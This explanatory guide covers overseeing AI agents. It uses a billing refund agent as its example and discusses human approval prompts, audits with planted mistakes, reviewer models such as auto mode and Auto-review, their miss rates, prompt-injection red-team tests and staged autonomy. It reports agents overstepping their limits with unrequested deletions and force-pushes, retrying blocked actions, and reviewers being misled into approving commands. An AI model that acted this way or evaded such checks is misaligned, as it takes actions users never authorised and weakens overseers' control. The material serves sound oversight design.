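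Half of the requests in that experiment were bad, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a billing employee. People would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, but the same prompt design still applies. A prompt that reads "Approve refund of $300?" hides the mistake that the billing agent is most likely to make. A better prompt would show that the account has two $300 charges, that they belong to different workspaces, and that the company can cancel a card refund only for a short time. For an action that affects many people, the prompt should put the number first, as in "email 3,000 customers".

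The software should take these facts from the account and the payment system, because the agent's own summary would repeat its misreading. Hossain and colleagues built their statements from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's description of it, and let reviewers open the entries behind each claim. They also advise showing reviewers where evidence is missing. If the software can't determine which workspace a charge belongs to, it should tell the employee.

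### Giving the reviewer time and knowledge

Even a good approval prompt needs a reviewer who can judge it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewers who know the work, gain nothing from approving, and can look closely without being penalized for missing output targets. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the job without AI. These recommendations rest mostly on older research about automation, not on trials with people who approve agents' actions. One central idea comes from Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

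The billing company can apply most of this at little expense. Its reviewers spend four hours a week on 120 cases, which it could split into four sessions of 30 cases each. Each session would end well before 50 prompts, the point after which Anthropic's testers blocked only 5%. Those figures come from coding, so the team should treat them as a starting point. The reviewers should be support employees who still settle some complaints from scratch, because they will recognise a customer with two workspaces. The company shouldn't pay them by the number of cases they close.

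For large refunds, the team could use what Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. The employee looks at the account and records what she thinks the company owes before seeing the agent's proposal. People tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view, so this order gives the company two separate judgments. Pre-commitment takes longer, so it suits a few large refunds better than all 120 cases.

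### Measuring attention with planted mistakes

The company can't tell from ordinary work what share of mistakes its reviewers catch, because a mistaken approval looks the same as a correct one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its testers.

If the team adds five false refund requests a week to the 120 real cases, it will have 60 results after 12 weeks. If employees catch 30 of the false requests, the catch rate is about 50%, give or take 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a working approval step from one that catches 13.6%, but not to compare individual employees.

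The planted cases should copy mistakes the agent actually makes, including the one about two workspaces, because an absurd $9,000 refund would be easier to catch. The software must ensure that approving a planted case moves no money and sends no email. The team should also have a second employee recheck a sample of refused requests, or it may reward people for refusing everything.

Between tests, the time spent on each case gives an earlier warning. If reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, the employee may have stopped reading. Neither sign is proof, because people also get faster as they learn.

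Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people will aim for a good score once the score affects them. An employee who fears for her bonus will learn to spot the planted cases. The company should tell its reviewers that it plants mistakes, and use the results to decide when they need a break, training or a better screen. If the catch rate stays low after those changes, the problem is probably the task, and the team should lower the refund limit or find a check that doesn't depend on a person's attention.

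## Using a second AI model to approve actions

A reviewer model is a separate AI model that approves or blocks actions an agent proposes, so the check doesn't depend on a person's attention. The best-documented ones check coding agents. Anthropic's auto mode checks most of the Claude Code actions that could do damage. OpenAI's Auto-review checks only requests by Codex, the company's coding agent, to leave its sandbox, a workspace that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

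### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out, and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. The program applies the user's own rules, which can block an action, allow it or send it to the user. Auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run any code at all.
2. Actions that only read go ahead, and so do edits to files in the project folder, where a programmer can look through the changes later. Files that hold Claude Code's own settings are an exception.
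3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers the same material again, but reasons through it before answering. The action runs unless this slower review also goes against it.

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, this command would reach the filter because it is neither read-only nor an edit to a project file. The review should then block it, since the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on his own machine.

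### What the reviewer sees and what counts as permission

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple look-ups) and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote to the user, so that the agent's justifications don't influence the reviewer. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate scanner checks those results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

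Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. A reviewer that also received the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on cases of overreach. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

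Auto mode treats any action the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. Some rules block an action no matter who asks for it, such as the built-in rule against sending code or secrets to outsiders. Other rules don't apply if the action is a listed exception or the user asks for that exact action. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

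Users can also set limits during a conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks every push until that person lifts the restriction in a later message. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the restriction may be lost if this removes the message that set it. Anthropic advises users who need certainty to write a permanent rule that blocks the action. The program enforces this rule without using a model.

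### OpenAI's review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex works inside its sandbox without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks the agent's requests to do things the sandbox forbids, such as reaching a blocked website or editing a file outside its folders. It also checks calls to outside apps when the tools' labels or the user's settings require approval. If a tool is mislabeled, its calls can therefore bypass the reviewer.

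The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for separating the reviewer from the agent doing the task, because an agent built to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Unlike auto mode's reviewer, this one receives tool results and the agent's visible messages. It can also look things up itself, but rarely does.

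The sandbox provides much of the protection in this design. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises companies to make narrow changes to the sandbox before they teach the reviewer to approve more. That wouldn't help the billing agent much, because refunds and sent replies always take effect outside any sandbox, so all of its consequential actions would need review.

### After a denial

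When the reviewer blocks an action, both programs tell the agent and let it continue the task. They also instruct it to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials. A false alarm is therefore a fairly minor problem, since the agent can often recover with one retry and without a person's help.

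An agent can keep retrying blocked actions until one gets through, so auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user has to approve the next action by hand. Codex stops its current stretch of work after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. During unattended runs, Claude Code skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task. It originally ended the whole run instead.

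Users can overrule either reviewer, within limits. A Codex user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code keeps a list of recent denials, and the user can retry an action from that list. If Claude Code's reviewer returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

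### False alarms and missed actions

A reviewer that blocks more actions can miss fewer dangerous ones, but it raises more false alarms. Anthropic's March 2026 figures show this trade-off within auto mode.

| Stage | False alarms, from 10,000 real actions | Misses, from 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, from 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
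| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 actions, and few people would put up with auto mode without that reduction. The slower review also lets through about five more of the 52 cases of overreach.

The 17% miss rate represents nine missed actions out of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The false alarm rate is based on far more data, although all of it comes from Anthropic's own staff.

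Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most of auto mode's blocks may be false alarms. If ten in every 10,000 actions were overreach (an invented figure), auto mode would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times instead of three, so Auto-review reduced interruptions by a factor of 240.

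Auto-review saved an impressive amount of time by approving 713 of the 720 requests, but this is little evidence of safety. Some of the approved actions may have been dangerous, and some of the seven denials may have been wrong. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if users would have approved them all. Those denials might still be right, because people often approve requests without reading them.

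OpenAI measured the catch rate on made-up cases because its real traffic contains few dangerous ones. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the cases in which the agent overreached, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It stopped 99.3% of the cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also counted destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI attributes the extra misses mainly to cases that weren't serious enough to block.

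Each company chose its own test, so Auto-review's 90.3% doesn't show that it is more accurate than auto mode, which caught 83% of its 52 cases. Real overreach may also be harder to recognise than a made-up example, because the agent is usually working towards something the user did ask for.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might have taken a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's approval of something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

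*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the overreach on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks (95% confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). The paper attributes the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% to a different kind of workload.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and a third coding agent, Qwen Code, on the same tasks. The AI reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions, so a block was poor evidence that an action was out of scope.

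The reviewers had little chance of doing better, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. The researchers then stated the scope in each request, such as a limit to one person's files in one part of the system, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

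| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting rates differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers didn't always give the same verdict on the same action. In three checks of the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

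Stronger reviewer models didn't produce a similar improvement. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with them. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the slower reviews, and the program counts a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked many more harmless actions as a result.

A clear scope also affects what the agent attempts. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Similarly, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing an explicit statement of consent from otherwise identical tasks raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%.

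Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. A programmer who writes one in a hurry will leave things out, and nobody has tested how much protection a partial statement gives. The billing team has an easier task, because it can write one statement carefully and use it for every complaint.

### Tests from later in 2026

By August 2026, Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, had tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the ones that had succeeded. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across Apollo's attacks, including another set that Anthropic never saw. On the unseen set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the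 miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have ended at nearly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

The 7% doesn't replace the March figure of 17%, which came from 52 cases of agents trying to help. Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would be likely to do unprompted.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the reviewer had almost no attacks to stop. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so Auto-review may not account for the whole drop. OpenAI released a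 new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

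These percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, so auto mode could have the lower share and still have caused more harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If Anthropic flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 63 contained serious harm, the share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 4,000 auto mode sessions and 96 contained serious harm, the share would be only 2.4%, despite the larger number of harmful sessions. This could happen if attempts that auto mode blocked also led to flags, adding many harmless sessions to the count. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

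Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work on live systems, and people who follow this advice have more opportunities to cause serious harm, which would make manual review look less safe. Longer unattended sessions in auto mode would have the opposite effect. Auto mode may be safer, but these figures can't establish that.

### What the companies don't guarantee

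Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In March it called the change to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that few people check that carefully, but the company still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

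OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee". OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The company is fixing those cases but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide certainty. It also doesn't offer Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is trying to do.

A reviewer also can't help when the user has switched it off. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when Codex had full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review running. For its own long-running agents, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate agent identities and monitoring.

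### A reviewer for the billing agent

A reviewer built exactly like auto mode's would probably approve the billing agent's most common mistake, a refund to a customer with two workspaces. The refund matches her request, and the reviewer never receives the account record that would show the mistake.

Yang and colleagues measured a similar problem in tasks that involved cancelling computing jobs. The cancellation command contains only a job number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Even when the scope was stated, models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the tool results, compared with 4% when they received them. The billing team should therefore have its software fetch the charges from the payment system and pass them directly to the reviewer. Amounts, dates and workspace numbers leave an attacker little room to plant instructions.

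Permission also works differently in billing. Claude Code allows many actions it would otherwise block when the user specifically asks for them, because the user owns the work. A customer who writes "refund $300 to my card today" is just as specific, but she can't authorise the company to pay her. The company should instruct the reviewer to treat her message as a claim to check, and to rely only on the company's rules for permission.

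Those instructions should also make a lack of permission enough reason to block an action. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually commenting that the effect was small or reversible. A reviewer might approve an unauthorised $20 refund for the same reason.

Under the cost rule, a cheap reviewer is worth using if it raises few false alarms. Suppose a model review costs one cent and catches 83% of mistakes, and 1% of refunds are wrong. Reviewing a $40 refund prevents an average loss of $0.33. If each false alarm costs $10, as before, a false alarm rate of 0.4% adds about $0.04 to the cost of the review. Claude Code's rate of 37% on the ambiguous tasks would add about $3.66. The reviewer saves money only if it wrongly blocks fewer than about 3% of correct refunds.

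For small refunds, the software's comparison of the two charges is a better check than a reviewer model, because it gives the same answer every time. The model is more useful for freely written replies, because no simple rule can recognise every way of admitting fault or promising money.

The team can test a reviewer model on past replies that employees have already judged. If it stops 45 of 50 bad replies, its true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. Testing it on several hundred good replies would give a usable estimate of how often it stops good ones. The reviewer can then send drafts it rejects back to the agent before an employee spends two minutes on them. An employee would still approve every reply that goes out.

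## Giving the agent more freedom in stages

The billing agent's standing rules let it issue small refunds without approval, but the team shouldn't turn that permission on for every customer at once, because on the first day nobody knows how often the agent gets real refunds right. The team can start by having the agent only suggest refunds, then give it more freedom as evidence builds up that it gets them right.

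### Five stages for small refunds

Each type of action needs its own sequence of stages. The one below is for refunds of up to $50 that pass the software's checks, assuming there are 100 a week.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Records the refund it would issue, while an employee settles the case without seeing that record | 150 cases, none wrong | Support manager | Not applicable |
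| 2. Act with approval | Issues a refund after an employee says yes | 150 more, none wrong when a second employee checks them | Support manager | Four wrong refunds in a batch of 150 |
| 3. Act within a small cap | Issues up to ten refunds a day alone | 150 more, none wrong when an employee checks them afterwards | Support manager and finance | The same, or any refund that breaks a limit |
| 4. Act for a few customers | Issues refunds alone, under the normal limits, for 20% of customers | 150 more, none wrong, and no rise in complaints or repeat claims | Support manager and finance | The same, or signs that someone is exploiting the agent |
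| 5. Widen | Does the same for half of customers, then all | An employee checks 20 random refunds every week | Support manager and finance, at each step | The same, or a new model or tool |

The proposals in stage 1 never reach the payment system, so stage 2 is the first real test of the refund tool. In stage 3, the cap limits the loss to $500 a day even if every refund is wrong. In stage 4, the agent works at full speed and customers can start to learn how it responds. The team should choose the stage 4 customers at random and keep each one in the same group, so it can compare them with customers whose refunds still need approval.

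The people who answer for the losses should sign off on moving the agent forward a stage, because the product team wants the release and will tend to interpret the evidence favorably. Moving back a stage shouldn't need a signature. Any support employee can already suspend refunds, and one who suspects a fault at 6 p.m. shouldn't have to find a manager first.

If nothing goes wrong, the agent reaches stage 5 after about 14 weeks. Stage 4 takes more than half of that time, since 20% of customers produce only 20 refunds a week.

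### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of its refunds wrong. The chance that *n* independent refunds are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three from the section on approval rules, and it is why each stage has 150 cases. If all 150 are clean, the limit is 2%, and the team had decided to send all refunds back to an employee above that rate. A limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean cases.

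The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is.

Each error that the team finds raises the limit.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Cases needed for a 2% limit | Cases needed for a 0.1% limit |
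|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | 237 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 315 | 6,300 |

One error in 3,000 cases therefore raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A single error should extend a stage rather than end it, because good agents make mistakes too. For example, an agent that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong has only a 47% chance of handling 150 without an error.

The team can use the cost rule to choose which limit to aim for, since review stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below c ÷ (d × L). If a review costs $0.50 and catches half of mistakes, the number of clean cases needed is three times the loss in dollars.

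| Action | Loss if wrong | Error rate at which review stops paying | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $40 | 2.5% | 120 |
| Large refund | $300 | 0.33% | 900 |
| Refund of an annual plan | $1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Account deletion | $2,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |

Even a 0.1% error rate means ten wrong actions a month if the agent takes 10,000. If each costs $1,000, the company loses $10,000 a month. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would cost $5,000 and prevent $5,000 of losses, so the company would break even on the review, but without it the mistakes affect ten customers a month. The manager who signs off should see the number of customers affected as well as the error rate.

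### What a clean record can hide

The rule of three assumes that checkers catch every mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm from a treatment to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If checkers catch only a share *d* of mistakes, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). If they catch half, the limit after 3,000 clean cases is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is about 0.7%. The billing team should measure its checkers with planted mistakes during stage 2. If they catch half, each stage needs 300 clean cases.

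Customers with two workspaces need their own limit, just as drug researchers apply the rule separately to patients of different ages and sexes. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean cases involved such customers, their limit is 5%.

The cases also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs recorded 720 failed attacks on each Claude model it tested in auto mode. If those were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%, but they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the test is closer to 72 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%.

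A team can fool itself by starting the count again after every error. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 150 right in a row. But over a year of 5,200 refunds, it would make about 104 mistakes, and if the count restarted after each one, a run of 150 correct refunds would be almost certain. The team should keep the errors in the count and start a new count only when it has changed the agent.

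### When old evidence stops counting

An agent's record on past refunds predicts how it will handle future ones only while the agent and its cases stay much the same. A new model may correct old mistakes but make new ones in cases the previous model handled safely. Because agents and models change quickly, Thareja and colleagues report which agent and model were behind each of their case studies.

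The models can change faster than the evidence accumulates. According to Anthropic's release notes, new default Opus models reached Claude Code in April, May and July 2026, and its changelog lists another on 22 September. The releases were roughly six to nine weeks apart, so at least one new model would probably arrive during a 14-week sequence. Since September, administrators have been able to restrict Claude Code to a list of exact model versions, which blocks new releases until someone adds them. The billing team should check whether its own supplier offers the same option.

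The software around the model changes too. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July. By 12 November, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.322, which Soldani (2026) checked against the documentation in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anthropic had added 41 pages to the documentation and removed 29 since his first edition, less than three months earlier.

When the team changes the model, it can test the new one on several hundred past complaints with known correct answers, which takes hours instead of weeks. A model that does badly should go back to stage 1. A model that does well could restart at stage 3, under the small cap, because old complaints can't reveal everything a new model might do. The team shouldn't use the same complaints to correct the agent and to test it.

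A new tool lets the agent make mistakes it couldn't have made before. If an agent that has handled refunds correctly gains the power to issue account credits, its record is little evidence about whether it will choose correctly between the two. New customers can have the same effect, even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, a company that starts selling to hospitals will get complaints about purchase orders and shared budgets.

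Hostile input is the hardest case because attackers adapt to the agent. The newer models that Trajectory Labs reported on resisted its attacks, but it had optimised those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who can practise on the current model may do better, so the team should repeat its attack tests after each change and keep the caps in place however good the agent's record is.

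### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic widened an agent's freedom in steps when it released auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as a research preview for Team plans. The announcement contained no test results and advised customers to keep using isolated environments. An administrator had to approve auto mode before anyone on the plan could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

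| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence Anthropic published | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Research preview on the Team plan | Its own tests, including a 17% miss rate on 52 cases of overreach | Administrators had to approve it and users had to select it |
| May to July | Pro plan in May, cloud providers in June, all users on 10 July | Release notes without test results | Users had to select it, and administrators could disable it |
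| 14 August | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | The experiment with 1,053 testers, outside attack tests and an analysis of flagged sessions | Users and Team administrators could set another default; Enterprise customers had to opt in |
| Late September | Default on cloud providers, then on every plan | Changelog entries without new results | Users could set another default, and administrators could disable it |
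| Late October | Default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | The August results, which cover only Claude Code | Enterprise administrators get an email before the default reaches them |

Anthropic's own staff were the first large group of users. Willison reports that two of them told him, the month before the August announcement, that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. This resembles stage 4, except that the group wasn't chosen at random. Anthropic's engineers understand the tool unusually well, so their experience is weak evidence of what a new customer would experience.

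Anthropic didn't publish the strongest evidence, its comparison with human reviewers, until 7 August, four weeks after it had made auto mode available to everyone and one week before the new default. Customers still had time to read it and choose another setting. In October, by contrast, Anthropic extended the default to other apps while noting that its published data covered only Claude Code. It says it used the earlier findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but a coding test can't measure how often auto mode's reviewer misses a badly judged email.

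Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* addresses some of this difference. Automatic approval is the default in the newer side panel of the company's browser extension, but the guide tells users to stay close, or consider approving each step, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. It also prohibits purchases and permanent deletions in every mode. Trajectory Labs ran its tests through its own browser connection, so they didn't cover the extension's safeguards.

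#### Who kept the power to refuse

On the Team plan, auto mode went from opt-in to opt-out. In March, it stayed off until an administrator approved it. By mid-August, new sessions used it unless a user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers had several more weeks to opt in, which Anthropic said would give administrators time to review the change.

By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can still switch modes at any time, and administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. Sessions still start in manual mode in organisations configured for US health privacy rules. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start in manual mode.

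Two smaller changes are useful to anyone planning how to withdraw freedom from an agent. Until version 2.1.251, sessions already running in auto mode stayed in it after an administrator disabled it. Now they leave auto mode when the new setting arrives. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs with no chosen mode always start in manual mode, where before some could start in auto mode. The billing team should test that its own off-switch stops cases already in progress.

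Claude Code also makes it easy to give the agent more freedom. When it asks for approval of a command, the user can answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the mode for the rest of the session. That may be reasonable for a programmer working on her own project, but a billing employee with 30 cases to clear shouldn't be able to move the agent up a stage by answering one of them.

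#### What Anthropic and its customers gained

Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. These users may already have been the most productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better code. Still, a gain of that size would explain why customers want auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

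Staff at all three companies keep some actions at an earlier stage. At Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his own code but approves each review that Claude writes of a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages. A cloud engineer at Gusto checks every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Their caution is more interesting because Anthropic chose these companies to promote its product. The billing agent messages a customer in almost every case, so it mostly does the kind of work that staff at two of these companies don't leave to auto mode.

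### What to measure after each step

Soldani advises companies to adopt agents only as fast as they can produce evidence about the agents' output. For the billing agent, that evidence comes from seven measures, each of which can improve while the agent gets worse.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions found later | Recent weeks look cleanest because their mistakes haven't surfaced yet |
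| Reversals | A low number may mean that reversing is difficult or that nobody noticed the mistake |
| Denials by reviewers | A high rate may mean false alarms, and a low one may mean a careless reviewer |
| Interruptions by employees | They fall when the agent improves, but also when people stop watching |
| Time spent on approvals | It falls when the cases get easier, but also when people stop reading |
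| Complaints | Customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received |
| Loss per thousand actions | Harmless actions dilute it, and one rare disaster can dominate it |

The denial rate is especially easy to overrate because it shows that the reviewer blocks actions, but not whether it blocks the right ones. Gusto found an auto mode denial in about 10% of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. To check whether the reviewer's decisions are right, someone has to look through a sample of the denials and a sample of the actions it allowed.

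The team needs to calculate loss per thousand actions separately for each type of action. Suppose the agent issues 100 refunds a week and loses $40 on one of them. That is a loss of $400 per thousand refunds. If the team also counts 900 account look-ups from the same week, the figure falls to $40 per thousand actions, although the company has lost the same amount.

Complaints are a poor guide to wrong refunds because the customer with two workspaces who gets $45 she wasn't owed is likely to be pleased. The team will hear about refunds the agent wrongly refused, and if it responds only to complaints, it will gradually make the agent too generous.

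The weekly check of random refunds corrects for much of this because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. It is better at finding large changes than small ones. If the error rate jumps to 10%, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chance is 46%, so the team also needs to add up the results over several weeks.

Checking refunds after they are made also costs money. At a 1% error rate, no longer reviewing 100 small refunds a week beforehand saves $50 of employees' time and adds $20 of losses, for a net saving of $30. Checking 20 of those refunds afterwards costs $10, and checking 60 would use up the whole $30.

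Good records make all these measures easier to interpret. Claude Code can export permission decisions and mode changes. Soldani notes that each event includes the identifier of the prompt that led to it, so a company can reconstruct everything the agent did in response to one instruction. The billing team should record the complaint, the model version and the stage with every action, so that it can count only the cases the current agent handled.

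Thareja and colleagues collect evidence about outcomes in a similar way. After a failed computation is rerun, their software prompts the scientist to choose one of four answers about whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. The software limits how often this prompt appears so that people don't learn to dismiss it. The developers hope the answers will eventually show which actions the agent can take without approval, such as restarting a computation after a repair.

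### Agents that learn what their users approve

An agent could also learn from the user's past answers when to move up a stage. This is appealing because commercial agents often make people choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions with little transparency or control, according to a survey by Michael and Roesner that Salerno and colleagues cite.

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. A small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how far its effects could spread, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig proceeds silently, proceeds and mentions the action in a summary, or stops to ask. It updates the model after every answer from the developer. Fixed rules override the score, so no number of approvals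 can unlock a file the developer has placed off limits.

The researchers trained Hedwig on the invented decisions of a cautious developer, then tested it on two programming tasks involving 11 file changes. Hedwig asked for approval six times, including all four times that a separate AI judge considered necessary. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instruction file, asked only twice and missed two of the four necessary requests. When trained on a permissive developer's history, Hedwig still asked four times when the judge considered it unnecessary. The test was tiny and involved no real developers, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would protect anyone.

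*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether a person would let an agent use a piece of personal data, based on that person's earlier decisions and those of people who decided similarly. Using other people's decisions can help when the person has made few of their own, but the system may then grant a permission largely because others would have.

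Both approaches learn from approvals, and people often approve things they shouldn't. Even the participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action let through about 40% of the overreach. An agent trained on those decisions would learn that much of its overreach was acceptable.

The danger is greatest when people have stopped reading the prompts. In Hedwig's test, an approval rate of 90% or more counted as a preference for fewer check-ins, yet Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. A tired employee who approves everything looks the same as one who trusts the agent. The agent then asks the tired employee less often, so she has fewer chances to deny anything and correct what it has learned.

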